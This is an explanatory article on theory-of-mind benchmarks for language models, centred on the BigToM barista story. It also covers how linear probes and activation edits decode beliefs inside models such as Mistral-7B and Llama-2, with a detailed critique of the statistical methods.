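# Belief representations inside language models: decoding them, editing them, and the effect on theory-of-mind answers

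## False-belief tests and the inside of a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write by predicting a text one small piece at a time. Most of these studies score only the model's answers, but a smaller group examines the numbers the model computes while it processes a story. When a character in the story is mistaken about something, those numbers carry information about both what the character believes and what is true. Researchers can decode that information, edit it, and see whether the model's answers change, but they disagree about how much these experiments show.

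### The false-belief task

Suppose a child watches Sally put a toy in a basket and then says that Sally thinks the toy is in the basket. The child may have considered what Sally knows, or may simply have reported where the toy is. These two approaches lead to different answers only when Sally is wrong about where the toy is. In a false-belief task, researchers therefore ask what a character thinks or will do after the character has missed a change in the world.

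The best-known example is the Sally-Anne test. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) gave it to autistic children and to two control groups, typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the toy to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket, although the toy is in the box. The test simplifies an earlier puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, in which a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer.

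Three-year-olds typically fail false-belief tests by picking the place where the object really is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Guessing between two options would put children at chance, so scoring reliably below it takes a consistent wrong rule, in this case that people look for an object where it really is. Some language models make the same error, as the scores further down show.

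Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is, and often exclude the children who get them wrong. Without these questions, a child who never noticed the move would say "cupboard" and pass by accident.

Even children who did notice may pass for a poor reason. According to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs until age* (2021), children who choose between two locations can answer correctly without understanding how other people think. A child who has learned only that people who were out of the room get things wrong will choose the wrong box, and with two boxes that is the right answer. With three boxes, two are wrong, so this rule no longer picks out the answer. The researchers in that report say children reliably understand false beliefs at six or seven, later than the usual estimate of four. The benchmark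 below offers two answers per question, so the same worry applies to it.

### BigToM and the story of Noor

Early tests of language models borrowed items from psychology. These items were few, often lacked control conditions, and might have appeared, exactly or in close copies, in a model's training text. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built a larger set called BigToM to avoid these problems. They wrote a template with one slot for each element of a situation: what the character wants, sees and believes, what event changes the world, and whether the character notices it. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, fill each slot with a single sentence, so an experimenter can change one sentence and leave the rest of the story as it is.

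Their standard example concerns Noor, a barista. A customer asks for oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the story's final sentence, Noor either sees the swap (the true-belief version) or does not (the false-belief version). The pitcher contains almond milk in both versions.

BigToM pairs such stories with three main types of question, and on the conference poster for the benchmark Gandhi and colleagues spell out the answers for Noor:

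| Question type | What the story reveals | Question | Right answer, true belief | Right answer, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | Whether Noor sees the swap | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk | Oat milk |
| Forward action | Whether Noor sees the swap | What will Noor do? | Go back to the fridge for oat milk | Make the latte with the milk in the pitcher |
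| Backward belief | What Noor does next, but not whether she saw the swap | What does Noor believe is in the pitcher? | Almond milk, if she goes back to the fridge | Oat milk, if she uses the pitcher |

Forward belief needs one step, from what Noor perceived to what she believes, or P(belief | percept) in the notation of probability. Forward action needs two, because the belief goes unmentioned and the model has to supply it on the way to the action. Gandhi and colleagues write this as a sum over the beliefs that Noor might hold. With the weights included, it is

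P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(belief | percept) × P(action | desire, belief)

If Noor missed the swap, she almost certainly believes the pitcher holds oat milk. Since she wants oat milk, she will probably use the pitcher.

In a backward-belief question, the reader has to infer a belief from an action. Noor pours from the pitcher, and the reader must work out what she thinks is in it without knowing what she saw. Bayes' rule weights each possible belief by its prior probability times the probability of the action given that belief. The prior has to average over Noor having seen the swap and not having seen it. Even perfect reasoning leaves some uncertainty, because she might have seen the swap but been in a hurry. People find these questions hard too. Human participants got 82% right in the true-belief version and 72% in the false-belief version.

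The full benchmark has 200 stories in 25 conditions each, or 5,000 items. One set of control conditions replaces the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. Another variation adds or omits a sentence that states Noor's initial belief. Many models did worse with the sentence, although it should make the task easier by removing the need to infer that belief. They seemed to keep answering according to the stated belief even after the character had seen it become false.

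### Scoring the two versions together

A false-belief score on its own can overstate a model's ability. A model that misses the swap will answer "oat milk" in both versions and be right in the false-belief one, like the child who never noticed that the chocolate had moved. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also answers the true-belief version of the same story correctly. This paired score, labeled "Both" in later papers, is the share of stories for which the model answers both versions correctly.

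The three published scores yield another useful number. Let T be the share of stories with the true-belief version right, F the share with the false-belief version right, and B the paired score. Then T − B is the share with only the true-belief version right, and F − B is the share with only the false-belief version right. Adding these gives

exactly one version right = T + F − 2B

The two versions have opposite correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer whether or not Noor sees the swap gets exactly one version of each story right. A high share of stories with only one version right is a sign that the model is insensitive to what she perceived.

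Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran BigToM on two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and listed the results beside those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. All the scores here come from stories that leave the initial belief unstated. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Question type | True belief | False belief | Both | Exactly one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
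| Mistral-7B | Forward belief | 95% | 33% | 31% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | Forward action | 92% | 30% | 26% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | Backward belief | 91% | 22% | 16% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Forward belief | 73% | 47% | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Forward action | 77% | 48% | 31% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Backward belief | 64% | 50% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | Forward belief | 99% | 98% | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Forward action | 98% | 81% | 79% | 21% |
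| GPT-4 | Backward belief | 86% | 53% | 40% | 59% |

On forward belief, Mistral-7B made the same error that three-year-olds make. It got only the true-belief version right on 64% of stories and only the false-belief version right on 2%. When it got just one version right, it was nearly always the one in which the character's belief agrees with reality.

A model that chose every answer by coin flip would also get exactly one version right half the time, so DeepSeek's 46% on forward belief is no evidence of a fixed answer. Zhu and colleagues describe its choices as closer to random guessing. They also grade an answer as invalid when the model fails to choose an option in the required format, so some stories in the last column have one right answer and one invalid one. Rounding in the published scores can shift each figure by up to two percentage points.

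The calculation also explains an odd result for GPT-4. On backward belief, adding the sentence about the character's initial belief lowered GPT-4's true-belief score from 86% to 62% and raised its false-belief score from 53% to 77%. The paired score stayed at 40%, and the share with exactly one version right stayed at 59%. The added sentence changed which version GPT-4 got right but didn't improve its ability to tell the two apart, so the rise in the false-belief score would be misleading on its own.

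### What happens inside the model

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, learned in training, that reflects what the token might mean.

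These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier word positions to the current one. Keller and Eisenmann use the word "bat" as an example. Its vector may at first have features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" occurred earlier in the text, attention can bring that information to "bat", and the animal features disappear. The layer's feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

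No layer starts afresh. There is a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Zhu and colleagues write out the attention part of this step as an equation, which in words is

new stream = old stream + the sum of what each attention head writes

Each head projects the stream into its own smaller space, gathers information from other positions, projects the result back to the full size, and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

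Activations are the vectors that a model computes at each layer and each word while it processes a text. Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Changing "sees" to "does not see" in Noor's story changes only the activations, from that point onward.

At the end of a question about Noor, the model has to produce "oat" or "almond" from the vector at the last position. Information about the swap, or about what Noor saw, can affect that word only if attention heads have moved it there, directly or through positions in between. Researchers can therefore look for this information in those heads and positions.

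### Decodable, effective, used

Three claims about Noor's belief and a model's activations are easily confused: (1) information about the belief can be decoded from the activations, (2) changing the activations changes the model's answer, and (3) the model uses the information when nobody edits its activations. Evidence for an earlier claim does not establish a later one.

Decoding uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A researcher collects activations from many stories, labels each according to what the character believes, fits the probe on some of the stories and tests it on the others. If the probe predicts well on the stories it was not fitted on, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. Zhu and colleagues obtained this result for some attention heads of Mistral-7B. But activations also contain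 much information that does not affect a given answer. For example, a probe might well detect that Noor's story takes place in a coffee shop, though her belief about the milk does not depend on the setting. Zhu and colleagues state that probing leaves it unclear whether the representations contribute to the model's reasoning, so they then edited them.

Editing usually means steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the answers change. If they do, and random vectors of similar size have little effect, then the chosen direction has a causal effect on the answer. This does not establish that the model relies on that direction when it is not being steered. Adding a large vector might favour one answer through a route that plays no part in ordinary processing, or produce activations that no real story would.

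Researchers test what the model uses with interchange interventions, which replace part of the activations from one input with those from another. They run the model on the story in which Noor sees the swap and save the activations at some location. Then they run it on the story in which she does not see the swap and insert the saved values at the same location. If that location carries Noor's belief in normal operation, the answer about her belief should change from oat milk to almond milk, while the answer to "What is really in the pitcher?" should stay the same. A prediction this specific is hard to satisfy by accident, and the inserted values are less likely to be unnatural than a steering vector because they come from a real story. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues use experiments of this kind to analyse Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open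 model that Meta released in 2024. They measure how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a given internal part, and they check whether the whole network behaves like a proposed step-by-step procedure.

A successful swap shows that a location can carry the belief in the stories tested, but the model may have another route to the answer. To check for one, researchers can remove the information, or disturb the weights that produce it, and see whether the model starts to fail. Tests that alter only the wording of a story show which features of the text an answer depends on, but not where in the model that dependence arises.

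These experiments all bear on a dispute over whether models answer correctly by tracking what the character knows or by using cues in the wording. Those who credit models with some theory of mind can point to scores like GPT-4's on forward belief, while sceptics such as Tomer Ullman and Natalie Shapira have found that small changes to a story can make models fail. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that much of the disagreement arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the answers people give, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without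 recognising itself. BigToM's paired score rules out a model that ignores what Noor saw, but not one that follows a similarly simple rule. A model could get both versions of her story right by answering with the first milk mentioned whenever the text contains "does not see", and with the second milk otherwise.

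## Decoding beliefs with linear probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang tested whether a linear probe can tell what a story's main character believes from the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues had reported in 2021 that single neurons in the human dorsomedial prefrontal cortex can encode information about other people's beliefs. In 2023, Jamali and two co-authors looked for the same thing in language models and reported embeddings that respond differently to true-belief and false-belief stories. That difference might reflect only whether the character saw the change in the story. Zhu and colleagues gave their probe a harder task, judging particular statements about the world.

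### One probe for each attention head

Each input is a BigToM story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk," with no question or instruction. The researchers record every attention head's output at the last token, by which point the model has processed both the story and the statement. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each input yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers each.

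Each input also has two labels. The oracle label is whether the statement is true in the story, and the protagonist label is whether it is true according to the main character. (Zhu and colleagues also treat the oracle label as the model's own belief, which is a separate question.) For every head and each label they fit a logistic regression:

P(label is "true") = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

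Here x is the head's vector, w is a list of 128 weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the results, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss = − average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Confident mistakes cost the most. The researchers then measure accuracy on separate validation items.

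They also fit a joint probe that predicts both labels at once. It has four classes, one for each combination of the labels, and a separate set of weights for each class. The probability of class k is

P(class k) = e^(w_k · x + b_k) / Σ_j e^(w_j · x + b_j)

Many heads decode the oracle label accurately. They occur in all but the initial layers, and those in the middle layers do best. On the protagonist label most heads do no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers passes 80%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the fitting on 100 random splits of the data, which gave these averages for the best head of each kind:

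| Probe | Best head | All items | True-belief items | False-belief items | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 50% |
| Joint | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% | 25% |

The ten best heads for the protagonist label are all in layer 10, with average accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the same bias towards the oracle label. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy on Mistral rose overall, so the model encodes some of the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

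### Two facts and four cases

How impressive is 78% on the protagonist label? Either statement about the milk can follow either version of Noor's story, which makes four inputs:

| Statement | Noor and the swap | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Sees it | True | True |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | Sees it | False | False |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Does not see it | True | False |
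| The pitcher contains oat milk | Does not see it | False | True |

The oracle label is the same whether or not Noor sees the swap. The protagonist label matches it if she does and is the opposite if she does not.

Suppose a head carries only two facts, each along its own direction: whether the statement is true in the story (o, which is 1 or 0) and whether Noor saw the swap (s, also 1 or 0). All a linear probe can do is weight them and add them up:

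score = a·o + b·s + c

The probe predicts "true for Noor" when the score is positive. It gets all four cases right only if the score is positive when o and s are equal and negative when they differ. But the two scores with o and s equal add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the two scores with o and s different. This sum would have to be both positive and negative, so the probe gets at least one case wrong. If the four cases are equally common, no linear rule on these two facts can exceed 75% accuracy, which is also the baseline Zhu and colleagues use in their significance tests.

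Logistic regression would normally fall well short of that ceiling. Noor believes half of the statements that are true in the story and half of the false ones. She also believes half of the statements when she sees the swap and half when she doesn't. Neither a statement's truth nor whether Noor sees the swap predicts her belief on its own, so the loss is smallest when both weights are zero and the probe guesses. This may be why probes on so many of Mistral's heads decode the oracle label well but can't decode the protagonist label at all.

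A rule that gets three of the four cases right makes all its mistakes in one version of the story, so it scores 50% on that version and 100% on the other. Head 16 in layer 10 instead scores 81% on true-belief items and 76% on false-belief items. These scores are unlikely to come from averaging a probe that fails on the true-belief version in some splits and on the false-belief version in others. The true-belief score would then switch between 50% and 100%, a standard deviation of about 25 points, whereas the published confidence interval implies about 6. The head therefore seems to carry a noisy version of the combination that the protagonist label requires.

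The joint probe's 79% is not evidence of such a combination. Its four classes are the four rows of the table, each a pairing of o and s. If a head encoded o and s along separate directions, the joint probe could reach 100% without any information about how they combine into a belief. Zhu and colleagues take its accuracy as a sign that some heads encode relations between the two perspectives, such as whether protagonist and oracle agree. In these stories, however, they agree exactly when Noor sees the swap, so detecting whether she sees it is enough to tell whether they agree. The same problem applies to their editing experiments, where the most effective direction comes from the joint probe.

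### Why a model might combine the two facts

A protagonist score that is reliably above 75% would show that the activations contain something that depends on the two facts together, but not that the model computes it in order to represent a belief. The protagonist label is the opposite of the exclusive or (XOR) of o and s, which is true when exactly one of them is true. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that linear probes can decode XORs from language models even where the combination has no obvious use. One of its tests used texts ending in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

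Commenters on the post suggested that such combinations arise by accident. An attention head has a limited amount of attention to divide among earlier words. If it helps to carry two features, it may write one slightly differently when the other is present. Over hundreds of dimensions, a small but systematic difference is enough for a probe to pick up the XOR. However, one commenter could not reproduce the effect, decoding each of two features with more than 90% accuracy but never getting above 75% on their XOR.

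In another comment, closer to Noor's case, the writer proposed that a model may routinely combine other features with the presence of "not", because "not" reverses the meaning of what it applies to. The true-belief and false-belief versions of Noor's story differ in little more than that word ("sees" against "does not see"), so combining features this way could produce the protagonist label without any representation of Noor. But what a character believes is obviously useful for predicting how a story continues, unlike the combination of "true" and "banana", so there is good reason for a model to compute it.

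Zhu and colleagues also measured how strongly each word of the story affects the activations along the joint probe's direction for false statements that the protagonist believes. The influential words concern the protagonist's desire and first actions, the event, and whether the protagonist noticed it. These are the parts needed to work out what the protagonist believes, but a rule based on wording would use them too, so the measurement doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

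Their comparison across question types is more informative. They fitted new probes on forward-action and backward-belief items, and the heads that gave accurate probes for one question type tended to do so for the others. The probe directions were also similar across types. Backward-belief stories never state whether Noor saw the swap, so the phrase "does not see" cannot by itself account for the similarity. But the researchers again compared directions from the joint probe, and part of each direction reflects only that the statement is false in the story. All three question types share that part, so the directions would be somewhat similar even if the models did not represent beliefs at all.

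### The best of 1,024 heads

When a researcher tests 1,024 heads and reports the best one, luck tends to inflate its score. The amount of inflation depends on the size of the validation set, which can be estimated from the published intervals. For head 16 in layer 10, the 95% interval extends 0.9 points on either side of the average over 100 splits, which implies a standard deviation between splits of about 4.6 points. Random sampling produces a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n items, so a p of 0.783 gives an n of about 80. The 100 BigToM stories outside the test set would supply 400 items at four inputs each, and a validation set of one fifth of those items would fit this estimate.

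With 80 validation items, a head at chance accuracy scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The best of 1,024 such heads should reach about 68% by luck, or less in practice, because heads that process the same text have correlated errors. Luck alone therefore does not explain a group of heads scoring above 80%.

Choosing the best of 32 heads on a single split could explain the gap between 75% and 80%. If every head in layer 10 had a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 85% on average. The averages over 100 splits are therefore a better guide, and on that measure the best head's accuracy falls to 78.3%.

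Zhu and colleagues report that the top heads exceed 75% with very high statistical significance, which is probably too optimistic. Their 100 splits repeatedly divide the same stories, so the narrow intervals show how much the result depends on the split, not how much it would change with new stories. If accuracy were measured once on 400 independent items, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and 78.3% would be only 1.6 standard errors above 75%. The four inputs from each story are not independent, so the true uncertainty is even larger. The researchers also corrected for testing ten heads, although they had picked those ten from 1,024.

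Still, 75% is a demanding standard, since a probe fitted to two separate facts would be expected to score about 50%. There is reasonably good evidence that some heads of Mistral-7B combine the facts, but poor evidence that any of them does so accurately, because even the best has an error rate above one statement in five.

### What makes a statement true in BigToM

The oracle scores are far higher, at 97% and more, but a probe might reach them without relying on the model's understanding of the story. The event in a BigToM story happens in both versions, so the statement that describes the state after the event is always the true one by design. Gandhi and colleagues had two experts check 100 of the templates, and the experts judged 92% and 96% of them to follow the assigned structure, so exceptions should be rare. A model that tracked only which state the story mentions last would have nearly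 all the information needed for the oracle label.

Some statements can be judged true or false without the story. The examples that Zhu and colleagues print are mostly mishaps: a monkey eats a farmer's mangoes, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes, sediment damages a coral reef, a florist's flowers wilt overnight. In these, the statement that describes damage or loss is the true one. In another story, about a potter named Fatima whose kiln switches itself on overnight, one of the two answer options describes the kiln as "unexpectedly hot". Researchers could measure how much such wording contributes to the probes' accuracy by fitting a probe to the statements alone, or by testing the probes on BigToM's control stories, in which the event is irrelevant and the original state remains true.

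Zhu and colleagues found much the same pattern on ToMi, an older benchmark with a different style of story, so mishaps are not the whole explanation. In their example, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope, and neither place is better or worse. Probes still decoded the oracle label from most heads, and from a few in the middle layers they also decoded the protagonist's. Heads with high accuracy on BigToM tended to have high accuracy on ToMi too, with a correlation of 0.86 in Mistral-7B. However, the probes could still be using order of mention as a cue, since the belt ends up in the place mentioned last.

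### Twelve models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to twelve models, all from 2023. Six are Meta's Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The base versions were trained only to predict text, and the chat versions were trained further on example answers and human feedback. The other six are Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and include one with extra training on instructions. Pythia's training data are public, so the researchers could be sure that they did not contain BigToM.

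Bortoletto and colleagues fit one probe per layer to the residual stream at the last token, rather than testing each attention head. This leaves at most 80 candidates per model instead of 1,024, so the best one is less likely to have scored well by chance.

Accuracy on the oracle label quickly approached 100%, and larger models reached that level in earlier layers. Even the smallest model, Pythia-70M, reached 95%. It is a very weak language model, and it seems unlikely that it can follow the events of a story, such as a swap in a coffee shop. The result is easier to explain if surface cues are mostly enough to predict the oracle label.

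The protagonist label was much harder to decode. In most models, accuracy was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. Larger models did better, but accuracy also differed between model families. It was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which is nearly the same size. Bortoletto and colleagues attributed this gap to training, as Llama-2 had processed nearly seven times as much text.

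Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, greatly improved the results for the smaller models. The researchers report gains of up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 points for Pythia-6.9B. The gains are smaller when comparing only the best layer of each Llama-2 model, and they fall from 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. The chat version of Llama-2-7B outperformed the 13-billion-parameter base model.

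In their plot of the best layers, accuracy rises from about 82% for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to about 92% for the one with 70 billion. The largest model exceeds the 75% ceiling by far more than any head in Mistral-7B does. Picking the best of many layers is unlikely to explain this margin. If 80 layers all had a true accuracy of 75% and varied independently, the best would be expected to score about 87% on 80 validation items, and the advantage from picking is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are so alike. A linear probe can therefore decode the combination of both facts quite well in the largest chat model.

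Bortoletto and colleagues also fit curves to accuracy against model size. They describe the growth as logarithmic for the base versions of Llama-2 and linear for the chat versions. Each curve is fitted to three models, which is too few to distinguish logarithmic from linear growth.

### What the controls rule out

A probe for Llama-2-70B has thousands of adjustable weights and, if the data are as described above, only a few hundred training items, so it could fit almost any labels by memorising the items. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues refitted the probes after randomly shuffling the protagonist labels, and every probe scored at chance. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, did not include this test.

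Shuffled labels have no connection with the stories, so a probe can fit them only by memorising individual items, which does not help with new ones. The Llama-2 probes did well on new items when the labels were real, so they must have found something that recurs across items, but it need not be belief. If every statement the character believes in a benchmark happened to be longer than the alternative, a probe that detected only length would score perfectly with the real labels. Shuffling the labels would remove their link with length as well as with belief, so this probe's accuracy would also drop to chance. The test therefore cannot distinguish a probe that decodes belief from one that decodes a confound in the stories.

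The probes could also hardly fail this test, because no probe can predict the shuffled label of an item it has never seen, however much it memorises. John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 control tasks, which inspired the test, gave each word a random label and kept that label in the test data. A probe with enough capacity could then do well by memorising words, so a low score was informative.

As a second control, Bortoletto and colleagues tested smaller probes. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, then trained new probes on only the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 of these directions. Much smaller probes generally recovered most of the original accuracy. Whatever the probes detect must therefore lie largely along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and not in faint details that only a probe with thousands of weights could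 exploit. But a surface cue might also lie along such directions.

Some probes scored far below chance, which reveals a problem that neither control addresses. A probe that found nothing should score about 50%. The protagonist probes scored below that in the early layers of all twelve models, and the plot of the best layers shows the smallest Pythia model at about 20%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting and say they had the same problem when they reproduced the experiments on Mistral. They also found that Zhu and colleagues' code replaces every accuracy below 50% with 50%, so some of the heads that appear to be at chance may have scored below it.

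A likely explanation comes from the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. When researchers split a small, balanced dataset at random, the two parts are not independent. If more than half of the training statements about India are true, more than half of the remaining ones must be false, so a probe that has learned "India means true" will do worse than chance on them.

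Splitting BigToM item by item would produce an extreme form of this. The statement that the pitcher contains almond milk occurs twice, once after each version of Noor's story, and its protagonist label is true in one and false in the other. Suppose a probe only memorises the label of each training statement. If four fifths of the items are used for training, then for 80% of the validation items the training set contains the same statement with the opposite label, and the probe gets all of these wrong. It guesses on the other 20% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 10%.

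With oracle labels, the same memorising probe would score 90%. A statement's oracle label is the same in both versions, so the probe would get the 80% right and half of the rest. Pythia-70M's scores, 95% on the oracle label and perhaps 20% on the protagonist label, are not far from what memorised statements would produce. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it also destroys the agreement between the two versions' labels, and Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled only the protagonist labels anyway.

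Zhu and colleagues also seem to have split their data by item. If they had kept whole stories together, every validation set would have contained as many true-belief items as false-belief items, and the overall accuracy would be exactly halfway between the accuracies on the two types. For the best joint head, those accuracies are 84.0% and 75.3%, so the overall accuracy would be 79.7%, but the reported figure is 79.0%.

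If this explanation is right, the high oracle scores should be re-examined, while the high protagonist scores become somewhat more convincing, because memorised statements lower them. Putting each story entirely in either the training set or the test set would show whether the explanation is right, with little extra work. Another useful check is to fit the probes to a copy of the model with scrambled weights, as the XOR post reports doing with Llama-2-13B. Anything a probe decodes from that copy can't come from what the model has learned.

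### Four changes to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also tested whether the protagonist probes depend on how the text is presented. They made four changes, none of which alters what Noor believes:

| Change | Example | Expected effect | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Harmful | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A statement from another story after the first, such as "The water valve is closed" | Harmful | Lower in all models |
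| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | Helpful | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence in the story that gives Noor's first belief | Helpful | Higher |

Accuracy on the oracle label stayed high throughout, and the misleading statement reduced it only to about 95%. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. The result for "in the end" supports this conclusion best, because those words only make explicit which moment the statement refers to and should not degrade a robust representation.

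The misleading statement is weaker evidence. In the printed example it comes last, and the researchers take activations from the last token of the whole text, so the probe has to decode information about the pitcher from the end of a sentence about a water valve. The model may still represent Noor's belief at the earlier statement about the milk, but not at the end of the text. Fitting the probe at the last token of the milk statement could test this.

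The improvement with the initial belief also calls for caution, because a probe might be detecting repeated wording. When the story contains the sentence "Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk", one of the statements repeats part of it almost word for word. Gandhi and colleagues found that many models answered questions less accurately when the story included this sentence. They tested other models, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a change to the prompt can raise a probe's accuracy while making the model's answers worse.

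The wording of the statement may also matter. Both research groups illustrate their method with the bare statement that the pitcher contains almond milk, but the full prompts that Bortoletto and colleagues print read "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", which they describe as the original format of Zhu and colleagues. With "Noor believes" in front, the protagonist label is the truth value of the whole sentence. The model still has to work out Noor's belief, but the wording already indicates that her point of view is relevant. Success with the bare statement would be more surprising, because nothing in the text would then prompt the model to consider her perspective.

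## Whose belief the “self” probe decodes

Zhu and colleagues interpret their probes as decoding the beliefs of "self and others", where the self is the language model and the others are protagonists such as Noor. Their evidence that the model represents its own belief is that a probe on the best head of Mistral-7B predicts the oracle label with about 98% accuracy. But they define the oracle as an omniscient spectator of the story.

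The oracle labels give the beliefs of an omniscient spectator, which can differ from the model's when the model misunderstands the story. Suppose Mistral overlooks the swap and treats the pitcher as full of oat milk. The oracle label for "The pitcher contains almond milk" is still "true", so training pushes the probe towards what happened in the story, even when the model believes something else. To test which of these the probe decodes, researchers could select stories where the model answers wrongly about the real milk and check whether the probe agrees with the story or with the answer.

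Noor and her pitcher do not exist, so even a model that never misreads their story could represent what is true in it without believing it. In the same way, a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* knows that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor without believing that anyone ever did.

### The story, the world and what the model says

If Noor's story were set in a town where water boils at 50°C, "Water boils at 50°C" would be true in the story. The model learned in training that water boils at 100°C at sea level. Its answer would depend on its role, so it would say 100°C as a physics tutor and 50°C as a resident of the town.

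BigToM cannot separate what is stated in the story, what the model believes (if it believes anything) and what it would honestly reply. The three should coincide because nothing in the model's training bears on what is in Noor's pitcher, so the story is the only source for an answer.

Truth probes respond to what a text has just asserted. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some of the test texts describe a picture that the model cannot see, so, as with Noor's milk, it has no knowledge of its own to compare with the text. One such text says that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of the picture, and then that the children are wet. The probes' output for the later sentence generally depended on the earlier one, though it often shifted after irrelevant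 sentences too. Schouten and colleagues avoided texts about particular people so that the probes would not pick up those people's beliefs, but they left open whose beliefs the probes had found.

Probes also respond similarly to facts and familiar fiction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement, including empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe that outputs "true" for statements about both boiling water and Frodo cannot be detecting only what the model takes to be real. However, the model may store the sentence about Frodo as an ordinary fact about a famous book, which it could not do with a sentence about Noor.

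Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, label fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as neither true nor false. They then retrain the probe with fictional statements counted as true, and record how many real truths it stops classifying as true. Across 21 models, familiar fiction generally disrupted these classifications less than invented statements with unfamiliar names did. The experimenter therefore chooses how to label fiction, and Zhu and colleagues' choice does not establish that the model treats fiction the same way.

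In role-play, what a model says can differ from what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They ran a truth probe on false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. A prompt alone made the model adopt the character's identity in every test, but the probe's scores for these statements changed little.

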